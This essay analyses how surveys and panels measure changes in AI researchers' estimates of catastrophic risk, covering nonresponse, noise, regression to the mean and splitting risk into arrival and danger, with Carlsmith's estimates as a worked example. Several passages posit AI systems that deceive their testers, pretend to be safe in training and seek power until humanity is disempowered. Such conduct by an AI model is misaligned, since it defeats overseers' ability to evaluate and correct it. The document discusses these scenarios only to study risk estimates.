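Asking non-respondents directly has drawn few replies. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), one invited speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. To see whether others like him were missing, they pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents by personal email, and three replied. Those three did not expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) especially late, but the other 25 might have. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Twelve people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

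Like a wording effect, a participation bias can cancel out of a measured change if it stays the same from one survey to the next. But the response rate fell from about 14% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, if we count every address. AI Impacts' figure of 15% for 2023 leaves out addresses that didn't work.

Suppose that half of all researchers are worried and half are not, with the same average estimates of 20% and 2% as before. In 2023 both groups respond at a rate of 14%, and the mean is 11%. In 2024 the worried respond at 12% and the unworried at 8%, perhaps because the unworried have tired of the subject. The overall response rate is then 10%, worried researchers make up 60% of the sample, and the mean is 12.8%. The mean has risen by 1.8 points, slightly more than the extinction mean actually rose, even though no one's beliefs have changed. There is no evidence that this happened, but a comparison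 of age, sex and citations wouldn't reveal it. In 2023, researchers with little interest in the topic also had a median of 5%, which is evidence about the level of concern that year but can't rule out a change in who responded the following year.

Survey analysts can partly correct for changes in the sample by giving each group the same weight in both years. For example, they could calculate how the mean would have moved if the share of respondents with degrees from Asia had stayed constant. This works for traits the survey records, but not for "worried" and "unworried", because a person who changes their mind moves from one group to the other, and holding the groups' shares constant would remove the change the analyst wants to measure.

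### The same researchers three years apart

A panel avoids the problem of a changing sample, provided that enough people return. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. Only 84 replied, and the team could match the forecasts of 49 to their earlier answers. In 2016 the combined forecast of these 49 people gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. In 2019 their combined answer to the same question was 2076. With so few people and such varied answers, the team could not statistically distinguish this 14-year delay from no change.

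Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample in 2019, which gave a date of 2060, almost the same as the 2058 they had calculated for the 2016 sample. The new respondents were asked about an easier target, in which machines would have to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition covered every task. Zhang and colleagues read the similar dates as a sign of stable views, but people with unchanged views should have given an earlier date for the easier target. Views may therefore have shifted towards later dates, which would fit the direction of the panel result. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the definition.

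Forecasts of specific achievements moved the other way, toward earlier dates. Respondents in 2019 gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. A researcher can be impressed by AI's recent progress in writing and still think machines are a long way from doing everything.

The panel also shows how losing people affects a result. In 2016, the 49 who later returned had given a date of 2062, four years later than the full sample. Both figures come from 2016 answers, so the gap reflects who stayed. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, made up 29% of those who didn't reply in 2019 and 14% of those who did. A panel with many dropouts can accurately measure change among the people who remain and still be a poor guide to the field.

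The 2019 evidence on the danger itself comes mostly from new respondents. They and the returning panel members gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The median was 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts surveys. Researchers may have become less worried and then more worried again, but the lower 2019 figure could also come from a different sample, a different definition of HLMI, or the habit of giving round numbers.

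### LEAP's matched forecasters

More recent panel evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Respondents used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their broad effect. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person divided their probability among the levels, and an average expected level was calculated from these probabilities.

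The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among the superforecasters. Most individuals moved little, with 74% ending within one point of where they had started. Another 15% rose by more than a point, and 11% fell by more than a point. These larger changes nearly cancelled out in the average, so finding the cause of its small rise would explain only the net change.

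The scale measures the size of AI's impact, not whether it is good or bad, so it does not measure p(doom). One person may move from level 8 to level 10 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases, and another because they now expect it to kill everyone. A forecaster could also become more worried without changing level, for example by deciding that a technology as important as electricity is more likely to be misused. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP question much closer to p(doom), about the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Asking the same people that question again would show far more about how their fear of AI has changed.

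LEAP's forecasters also write down their reasons, but these explain why they hold a forecast at one time and may not explain why they changed it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes forecasters who agreed on the direction of AI's effects but disagreed deeply about why. Some attributed high company valuations and the building of data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues without adding staff. The institute's account of the 2025–26 comparison reports how far people's forecasts moved but doesn't give individuals' reasons for changing them. To find those reasons, analysts would have to compare each person's two explanations and see what had been added or dropped. Even this could miss the reason for a change, because a forecaster might give the same reasons both times but weigh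 them differently.

### Noise and regression to the mean

Some of LEAP's movement is probably noise. Someone who thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity could put most of their probability on level 8 one day and spread it up to level 10 on another. If noise were the only cause, large rises and large falls should be about equally common. Of the 264 people, about 40 (15%) had large rises and about 29 (11%) had large falls. If each of these 69 people had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would still happen more than one time in five. The difference is therefore weak evidence of a general shift towards higher impact. The rise in the average is better evidence, because it uses everyone's answers, including the many smaller changes.

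Noise also causes regression to the mean, in which people who give unusually high or low answers tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. An extreme answer is more likely than a typical one to contain a large error in the same direction, and the error is unlikely to repeat itself fully. If people's beliefs and the amount of noise stay the same, a simple estimate of the second answer is:

*expected second answer = group mean + r × (first answer − group mean)*

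Here *r* is the reliability of the answers, meaning the share of the variation between people that reflects lasting differences in what they believe. If the group's mean p(doom) is 10% and *r* is 0.6, people who first answered 30% will average 22% the next time, and people who first answered 2% will average 5.2%. If an experimenter chose the people who had answered 2%, gave them a new AI model to try and asked again, their average would more than double even if the model had no effect. The experimenter could discover that the model hadn't caused the rise by also asking again people who had answered 2% but hadn't tried it, since their average would rise by the same amount.

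The same problem affects articles about people chosen because their estimates changed a lot. A rise from 3% to 20% is more likely than a small rise to include an unusually low first answer or an unusually high second one. Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation for the larger rise among LEAP's superforecasters, although they started lower than the experts. The institute had classed them as superforecasters before they answered, so errors in their individual answers would tend to cancel out in the group's average.

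The best way to measure noise is to ask the same people the same question again after a short time, such as a week or two, when little has happened that could change their beliefs. If 20% of LEAP's forecasters moved by more than a point within a week, most of the large changes over nine months could be noise. If only 2% did, most of those changes would be real. Where noise has the same spread each time and is unrelated to real changes in belief, analysts can subtract it:

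*variance of real change = variance over nine months − variance over one week*

Suppose individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point over nine months and 0.8 over one week. The variance of real change is then 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6, and noise accounts for 64% of the nine-month variance. This calculation shows how much real change there was in the group, but not which individuals changed their minds.

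Choosing how long to wait before asking people the same question again is difficult. After a day, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look steadier than they are, but after several months their beliefs may really have changed. LEAP's two surveys were nine months apart, and those of Zhang and colleagues were more than three years apart, which leaves plenty of time for both noise and real change.

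Asking people the same question several times in quick succession doesn't show how steady their answers are if they learn something in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see their peers' reasoning between rounds and can revise their answers, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A change between rounds could therefore be noise or the effect of a good argument. A randomly chosen group that rated the risks again without seeing anyone's reasoning would help separate the two.

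### Differences between people and changes within a person

Surveys often report which traits go with a high or low level of concern, but a trait that hasn't changed can't by itself explain why someone's concern has risen. In Field's survey, respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers, and just a tenth of the people Field contacted responded, but the gap is wide. If a safety researcher's p(doom) rises from 15% to 25%, her profession may have affected how she reacted to news, but something else must have changed, because she was already a safety researcher before the rise.

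Familiarity with safety concepts is a more plausible cause because it can change, and the least concerned experts in Field's survey tended to be the least familiar with them. Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by teaching these concepts. That would raise concern only if learning them makes a person more worried, and comparing different people can't establish that.

Differences between people may not show how learning changes one person's estimate. An engineer who knows one safety concept might have a p(doom) of 6%, and a safety researcher who knows four might have a p(doom) of 30%, a difference of eight points per extra concept. But if the engineer learned the other three, her estimate might fall to 3%, because she would also read about ways to prevent each danger. The safety researcher may have learned the terms because she was already worried.

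A panel study could test this by measuring familiarity and concern in the same people several times. If those who learned the most went on to become more worried than those who learned little, that would support Field's interpretation. If people became worried first and read more afterward, a single survey would show the same correlation, but teaching people the concepts might do little to change their estimates.

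## When arrival dates and danger are reported as one number

Suppose a panel survey asked one researcher for her p(doom) every year, with the same wording and no measurement error. A rise from 4% to 16% would be a real change in her belief, but it could be because she expects AI sooner than she did or because she thinks it more dangerous whenever it arrives. Either change would raise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by a given date.

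Public warnings often combine how soon dangerous AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. Christiano's view that humanity will lose control if it builds superintelligence without better alignment did not include an estimate of when anyone might build it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now thinks there is a real chance that people will disastrously and permanently lose control of AI "in the very near term". He may have changed his mind about how near such AI is, how hard it will be to control, or both.

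Every estimate with a deadline is the product of two probabilities:

*P(doom by T) = P(AI by T) × P(doom by T | AI by T)*

T is the deadline, the upright bar means "given", and doom means a catastrophe caused by the AI in question. That AI can't cause a catastrophe unless it exists, so the equation holds for anyone whose probabilities are coherent. P(AI by T) is the arrival probability, which comes from the person's timeline, and the other factor is the conditional risk.

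Neither factor, arrival or danger, can exceed 100%, so a very high estimate with a short deadline sets a high minimum for both. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI as reportedly putting the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Under that condition, his estimate implies at least a 70% chance that dangerous AI arrives within three years, and at least a 70% chance that it causes extinction within that period if it does arrive. Most estimates are much lower and reveal much less about either factor. A p(doom) of 4% could come from someone who thinks AI is almost certain to arrive but mostly harmless, or from someone who thinks it is unlikely to arrive but deadly.

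### Dividing a rise between the two factors

Say the researcher first gave AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and put the conditional risk at 10%. A year later she gives 80% and 20%:

*0.40 × 0.10 = 4%*

*0.80 × 0.20 = 16%*

To find how much of the 12-point rise came from her timeline, an analyst might change the arrival probability first. This raises the estimate from 4% to 8%, and changing the conditional risk then raises it to 16%, so the timeline accounts for 4 points and the danger for 8. If the analyst changes the conditional risk first, the danger accounts for 4 points and the timeline for 8. The split depends on the order because adding 40 percentage points of arrival probability raises the estimate by 4 points when the conditional risk is 10%, and by 8 points when it is 20%.

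We can't divide the rise between the two changes by comparing her new estimate with what it would have been without each one. If only her timeline had stayed the same, her estimate would now be 8% instead of 16%, and the same is true if only her view of the danger had stayed the same. Each change therefore made a difference of 8 points. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 16 points for a rise of 12, because the 4 points that needed both changes are counted twice.

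One way to make the shares add up is to average over the possible orders, which gives each factor 6 points. This average is called the Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the contributors. Another way is to use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Her estimate quadrupled because each factor doubled, and log 2 is half of log 4, so each factor again gets half of the rise.

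The two methods give the same result here only because both factors grew in the same proportion. Suppose instead that her arrival probability had gone from 10% to 80% while her conditional risk fell from 40% to 20%. Her p(doom) would still have risen from 4% to 16%, but the methods would give different results. The table shows how many points each method assigns to each factor.

| Method | Both factors double: arrival | Both factors double: risk | Arrival up, risk down: arrival | Arrival up, risk down: risk |
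|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change arrival first | +4 | +8 | +28 | −16 |
| Change risk first | +8 | +4 | +14 | −2 |
| Average the two orders | +6 | +6 | +21 | −9 |
| Use logarithms | +6 | +6 | +18 | −6 |

Nothing more we could learn about the researcher would show that 21 is right and 18 is wrong, because the methods would give different answers even with a complete and honest record of her probabilities. Logarithms suit someone who thinks in ratios, though they fail if an estimate is ever zero, and the average suits someone who thinks in percentage points. An analyst who picks one is adopting a convention rather than discovering something about her mind.

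Her diary records when each rise happened, but the size of each rise depends partly on which news came first. In the case where both factors doubled, suppose she changed her timeline in March and her view of the danger in June. Her estimate then stood at 8% in April, and the change in timeline had added 4 points. If the same two pieces of news had reached her in the opposite order, the change in timeline would have added 8.

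### When the date affects the danger

All these methods assume that an analyst can change one factor and leave the other alone. Often that isn't possible, because many people think AI would be more dangerous if it came soon. Suppose the researcher is certain that AI will arrive before the deadline. She puts the risk at 30% if it arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. One year she gives early arrival a 20% chance, and the next year she gives it 60%:

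*0.20 × 30 + 0.80 × 10 = 14*

*0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 10 = 22*

Her arrival probability was 100% both times, so an analyst using the two-factor equation would attribute the whole 8-point rise to conditional risk and might report that she had become more pessimistic about controlling AI. But she has changed only her estimate of when AI will arrive, not her views about early or late AI.

People usually link the two because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expected it to be very difficult to build a capable AI system that would never seek power in unintended ways, but remarked that 50 years was a long time to make progress. Someone who shares that view and then comes to expect such systems within five years loses most of that reassurance. Someone else might think late AI is more dangerous because many more companies and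 governments would be able to build it by then, so expecting earlier dates would lower that person's estimate of the average conditional risk.

A deadline also links arrival dates to estimates of danger, even for someone who thinks the date makes no difference to how dangerous AI is. Respondents to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* estimated how soon machines far better than people at most professions would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. Someone who accepts both estimates, and thinks only these more powerful machines could cause a catastrophe, would put the chance that the dangerous machines exist by 2100 at 10% if HLMI arrives in 2098 and 75% if it arrives in 2070. Her conditional risk for 2100 therefore depends heavily on when in the century she expects HLMI.

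An analyst can do better by splitting the period before the deadline into shorter ones:

*P(doom by T) = the sum, over all periods, of P(AI arrives in the period) × P(doom by T | AI arrives in the period)*

This version correctly attributes all 8 points of the researcher's rise from 14% to 22% to her timeline, because neither the 30% nor the 10% changed. If those figures had also changed, dividing the total change among the causes would again require choosing a method. The bigger practical obstacle is that hardly anyone who states a p(doom) breaks it down by period.

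### Carlsmith's 5%

Carlsmith's 2021 report is a rare case in which somebody published both factors and then revised the total. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070 as a result of seeking power in ways nobody intended. He broke this into six claims, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them (65%).
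- There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
- Making them safe will be much harder than making unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of those in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, on the order of a trillion dollars (65%).
- This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

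*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05*

The 65% for the first claim is an arrival probability. The other five multiply to about 8%, which is the conditional risk. In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that this 8% implied he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right if he were facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that. In May 2022 he added a note to the report putting his overall estimate at more than 10%.

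Arithmetic limits how much of this revision could have come from timelines alone. If the conditional risk had stayed at 8%, even certainty that the systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised the total only to 8%. However, Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit his six claims. With two points added, his original estimate would have been 7%, and he could have passed 10% without any change in conditional risk, but only by becoming about 93% sure that the systems would arrive by 2070. So his estimate of the conditional risk very probably rose. It may have risen partly because he came to expect the systems earlier within the period, in which case timelines would explain some of that increase too.

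Carlsmith's own explanation is that he had been holding two judgments that didn't fit together, the 8% that followed from his claims and the much greater fear he expected to feel. Once he noticed the conflict, he could raise the estimate without learning anything new about when AI would come or what it would do, so crediting that part of the rise to timelines or danger would be misleading. He also allows that he may have received worrying evidence in the meantime, and he doesn't claim to know how much of the change it explains. The 2022 note gives only a new total, so nobody can compare the six probabilities before and after.

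The method may have produced the inconsistency. Carlsmith warned in the report that people estimating a long chain of claims may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and that they tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each additional claim lowers the total. He redid the estimate with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He recognised that this was a weak check because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. A rise from 5% to just over 10% is not far outside that range.

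### Earlier dates beside a steady median

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%. If people estimate p(doom) by multiplying the probability that HLMI arrives by the risk if it does, one might have expected the estimate to rise.

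The earlier date doesn't seem to result from how respondents had to answer, because the wait for HLMI shortened by 12 years in both versions of the question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that respondents who supplied years put HLMI 29 years away and those who supplied probabilities put it 46 years away. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34.

The simplest explanation for the steady median is that the extinction question had no deadline. A researcher who now expects HLMI in 2047 instead of 2060 is no more confident that it will eventually arrive. Her p(doom) should rise only if she thinks an earlier arrival is more dangerous. The chance of a very early arrival also hadn't changed much. According to Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved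 one year earlier on average, and 11 of those forecasts moved later. Most of the 13-year shift must therefore have come from people who had expected HLMI to take many decades and now expected it to take fewer. Someone who fears AI arriving before anyone is ready may not see much difference between 2060 and 2047.

Rounding could have hidden a small rise. If a person's arrival probability goes from 70% to 80% while the conditional risk stays the same, an estimate of 5% becomes 5.7%, and most people would still write 5%. Respondents favour familiar numbers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. But rounding is unlikely to have hidden a large rise, because some people who were already close to writing 10% instead of 5% would have switched, raising the mean. The mean for the general extinction question rose by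 only half a point, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

The two factors may also have moved in opposite directions. The AI Impacts question about "extremely bad" outcomes, which assumes that HLMI will exist, comes close to measuring conditional risk directly, and its mean fell from 14% to 9%. For p(doom) to stay unchanged, the probability that HLMI would ever arrive would have had to rise by more than half, which is impossible if researchers already put it above 64% in 2022. Offsetting changes may have played some part, but they don't fit these figures well.

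The same answers suggest that many respondents didn't calculate their overall risk by multiplying the probability of HLMI by the risk given HLMI. In 2023 the mean estimate was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI and 9% for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI. Dividing the overall risk by the conditional risk should give the probability that HLMI arrives, but here it gives 180%. AI that falls short of HLMI could also cause a catastrophe, but it would have to account for more than seven of the 16.2 percentage points. The five-outcome format of the conditional question probably lowered its mean. Even so, the mismatch is what one would expect if people answered each question from a general impression. Someone who answers that way can change their HLMI date by decades without reconsidering their p(doom).

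AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, which shouldn't have caused the pattern but makes it harder to investigate. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 1,321 answered the general extinction question. Since there were 2,778 respondents in all, at least 257 must have answered both. An analyst could check whether those among them who expected HLMI sooner also gave higher risks. Another possibility is that the researchers whose dates moved most may think AI is almost harmless. If someone puts the risk at 0.1% given that HLMI arrives, doubling her probability of arrival still leaves her p(doom) far below 5% and doesn't change the median.

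Respondents may not have had HLMI in mind when they thought about extinction. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey they gave the full automation of every occupation a 50% chance by 2098, which is 56 years later than their date for HLMI. Someone who associates catastrophe with machines that have taken over every job would use the later timeline, while someone who shares Carlsmith's concerns would need a timeline for systems that plan and seek power, which might arrive well before machines can do everything.

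The 2024 results are another reason not to read much into the medians. The median date for HLMI moved only five years earlier, but this time the median estimate of extinction risk doubled to 10%. Taken at face value, the medians would mean that a 13-year shift in timelines had no effect on fear of AI and a five-year shift had a large one. The mean for the extinction question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so a modest shift in the answers was enough to double the median.

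### New models and new failure modes

When a researcher says that a new model raised her p(doom), she may think dangerous AI is more likely to arrive by a given date, more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, or both. A model that plans well over long tasks is evidence that the AI she fears will arrive sooner, and it may also change what she expects to happen afterwards. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive to build the systems he feared, mainly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out to be unnecessary for most useful work. A commercially successful AI agent would be evidence against that. If it led someone using his figures to raise the probability of arrival from 65% to 85% and the probability of strong incentives from 80% to 95%, her p(doom) would rise from about 5% to 8%, and her estimate of the risk if such AI arrives would rise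 from about 8% to just over 9%.

The automation of AI research ties arrival dates and danger together even more closely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. It could make more powerful systems arrive sooner, and many of those interviewed feared that progress would then speed up out of public view and leave power in few hands. A researcher who sees early signs of such automation might reasonably revise her estimates of both timing and danger at once, and she would have little basis for saying which revision mattered more.

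How much she revises her estimate also depends on what she thinks the signs show. *Will AI kill us all* mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that improve its ability to make further changes. The article adds that such results don't by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, so the same demonstration might move an academic's timeline much less than a company researcher's.

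Learning of a new failure mode mostly affects conditional risk. Carlsmith thought that an AI system might pretend to be safer than it was so that people would put it into use, but he regarded this as a fairly specific behaviour and wasn't sure how common it would be. Suppose a reader who had accepted all his figures then saw strong evidence that advanced systems deceive their overseers. She might raise the 40% for his third claim, about the difficulty of making the systems safe, to 60%. Her p(doom) would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%, but she would still expect the systems to arrive at the same time.

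A failure mode can still affect the timeline indirectly. If developers find that their models deceive them, they may delay the next one, or a government may force them to. The arrival probability then falls while the conditional risk rises. Capabilities and failure modes can also be hard to tell apart. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which recasts Carlsmith's argument as a series of separate claims, lists advanced capability separately from power-seeking. It also includes a precondition called situational awareness, meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A researcher who observes this in a new model has seen the model become more capable and also gain something it would need to behave well only during training.

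### Estimates without a deadline

The arrival probability matters less when p(doom) has no deadline. It is then the chance that AI ever arrives, which many researchers put close to 100%, and moving the HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 barely changes it. Surveyors can remove the arrival probability entirely by having respondents assume that the AI will exist at some point, as AI Impacts and Müller and Bostrom did when they asked about its long-run effects.

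But timelines still affect the answers when the question has no deadline. The researcher whose estimate went from 14% to 22% was already certain that AI would arrive, so the estimate would rise by the same eight points. Progress can also change the estimates of people who doubt that such AI is possible at all. If someone with a conditional risk of 10% raises her probability that it will ever arrive from 50% to 90%, her p(doom) goes from 5% to 9%, even though she thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. Dropping the deadline also removes a useful reminder. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

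Conditions other than the date can cause similar confusion. The question at the Harvard event described in the previous section included a note about AI advances being "unimpeded" that was not in the original AI Impacts question. Williams's 70% likewise assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and put the risk at 10% in that case, his overall estimate would be 40%. A new treaty could then sharply lower his overall estimate without changing the 70%.

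Asking about specific arrival dates would remove more of the timeline's influence. A survey could ask for the risk if HLMI arrives in 2035 and, separately, the risk if it arrives in 2060. If both estimates rose between one year's survey and the next, a change in when respondents expect HLMI could not be the direct cause. But 2035 would be a year closer by the second survey. A respondent who had counted on safety research advancing in the year between surveys, and saw little progress, would have reason to give a higher risk for 2035 even if she had learned nothing new about AI itself.

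## Evidence that was expected and dangers not yet considered

A researcher who raises her p(doom) after the release of a new AI model may have expected that model for years. Her old estimate should then have allowed for most of what she would learn from it, so a large jump needs some further explanation. But her old estimate could not have allowed for a danger that had never occurred to her, so discovering one could explain a large jump.

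### The expected-update rule

Carlsmith discusses expected evidence in an essay about changes of mind that people can see coming. In his example, someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her credence today should therefore be 42%:

*0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 10 = 42*

When the model arrives she will move up to 50% or down to 10%. The average of those two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, is the 42% she already holds. The general version comes from a basic law of probability:

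*P(doom) = the sum, over all possible pieces of news, of P(news) × P(doom | news)*

This equation holds whenever exactly one of the possible pieces of news must arrive. If she will respond to each piece by adopting her current credence conditional on it, the right-hand side is the average of her possible later credences. A coherent person's present credence must therefore equal the average of the credences they might hold later. This is the expected-update rule. If her average were higher than her present credence, she would already have a reason to raise her present credence.

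Someone who breaks the rule can agree to bets that she will regret. Carlsmith imagines a person who, thinking about the model from a distance, puts doom at 20% if the model turns out to be scary smart. In that event she would value a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs at $20, so she agrees to sell one for $30 if such a model appears. The model appears and frightens her far more than she predicted. Her estimate is now 50%, and she has to sell for $30 a ticket she thinks is worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of who would collect the winnings.)

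The rule applies only to people who trust their later selves. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but that gives her no reason to worry more today. Carlsmith tends to trust his future views on AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let *p* be her credence now, and let *q* be the chance that it later reaches at least *x* times *p*. Credences can't fall below zero, so the average of her later credences is at least *q × x × p*. That average must equal *p*, which gives:

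*q × x × p ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x*

A researcher whose p(doom) is 5% should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 10%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 50%. The bound also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% gives safety a 0.01% chance, so she should think there is at most a 1% chance that her estimate of safety will ever rise a hundredfold to 1%, which would lower her p(doom) to 99%.

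Someone whose estimate is very small should think it very unlikely that they will ever become much more worried. Carlsmith cites a figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, from the philosopher David Thorstad, who has since called it too generous and doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all. Anyone with that estimate should see at most a one-in-50,000 chance of it ever reaching 1%. But few people who state such a number have a worked-out set of beliefs behind it. In an imaginary dialogue in the essay, someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato answers one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. She was only picking numbers, but by the same bound she should have been nearly certain that she would never make that change.

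### Rises that a person can foresee

The expected-update rule fixes the average of a person's later credences, but it doesn't stop her from predicting which way she will move. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell her so. If there is a waterfall, she gives a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is now 8%, and after a mile it will be either 10% or zero:

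*0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 8*

She can be 80% confident that her estimate will rise only because it would rise slightly, from 8% to 10%, but would otherwise fall to zero. Her confidence is exactly at the bound, since 10% is 1.25 times 8%, and 1/1.25 is 80%.

Carlsmith thinks people with low credences should usually expect them to fall further, because evidence tends to point towards the truth, and they think the truth is probably safety. The waterfall is an exception because the passenger can't tell a big one from a small one until she is close. Some people may think about AI in the same way. They expect advanced AI within decades, give it a small chance of killing everyone, and doubt that anyone will be able to tell beforehand whether it will. They should become slightly more worried each year that progress doesn't stall. But this reasoning can't take someone from 8% to 50% merely because the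 sign wasn't there.

### What an expected model can explain

The person who began at 42% moves to 50% if the model is scary smart. More generally, if she gave the model a chance *q* of being that capable, learning that it is can multiply her estimate by at most 1/*q*. The limit is 1.25 times if she gave it an 80% chance, and about 1.05 times if she gave it 95%. A researcher who describes a model as "right on trend" and also says that its release tripled her p(doom) has left something out of her explanation.

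The jump in her estimate can also differ from the amount due to the model, which depends on what would have happened without the model. If its maker had not yet released it, her estimate would still be 42%, so the model accounts for eight points. If the company had released a disappointing model instead, her estimate would be 10%, so the model accounts for 40 points, most of which were already in her estimate before the release.

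Details of the release may still justify a large jump. Her 80% might have consisted of a 60% chance of a capable model that behaves well, after which she would put doom at 40%, and a 20% chance of a capable model that deceives its testers, after which she would put doom at 80%. Averaged over the two, her estimate given a capable model is the same 50% as before:

*(0.60 × 40 + 0.20 × 80) / 0.80 = 50*

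If the testers then catch the model deceiving them, her estimate should rise from 42% to 80%. She may tell an interviewer that "the new model" changed her mind, but she had expected its capability, and most of the rise came from its deception.

### Several explanations for the same jump

Someone might say 10% before the release and 50% after it. The table gives four explanations for the change and the beliefs she might have held beforehand under each.

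| Explanation | Chance she gave to a scary-smart model | Her earlier estimate of doom if it came | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had not really expected it | 11% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| She had not thought through what it would mean | 80% | none | 10% | 50% |
| Seeing the model made the danger vivid | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| She met a new consideration | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

If she had not really expected the model, the jump can be coherent. If she gave such a model an 11% chance of appearing, and put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it did and 5% if it didn't, her overall estimate would have been about 10%. It would then rise to 50% when the model appeared. She may now feel that she always knew it was coming, but her memory of her expectations is weak evidence of what they were.

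If she had not thought through the consequences, her old 10% was an overall impression that she never divided into cases. If she had asked herself how worried a scary-smart model would make her, and answered 50%, her estimate would have been above 40% all along. In that case, the release prompted an overdue correction but gave her little new evidence.

The last two rows have identical numbers, so an analyst couldn't distinguish vividness from a new consideration even with a complete record of her earlier probabilities. The analyst would need to know what she was thinking about on each occasion.

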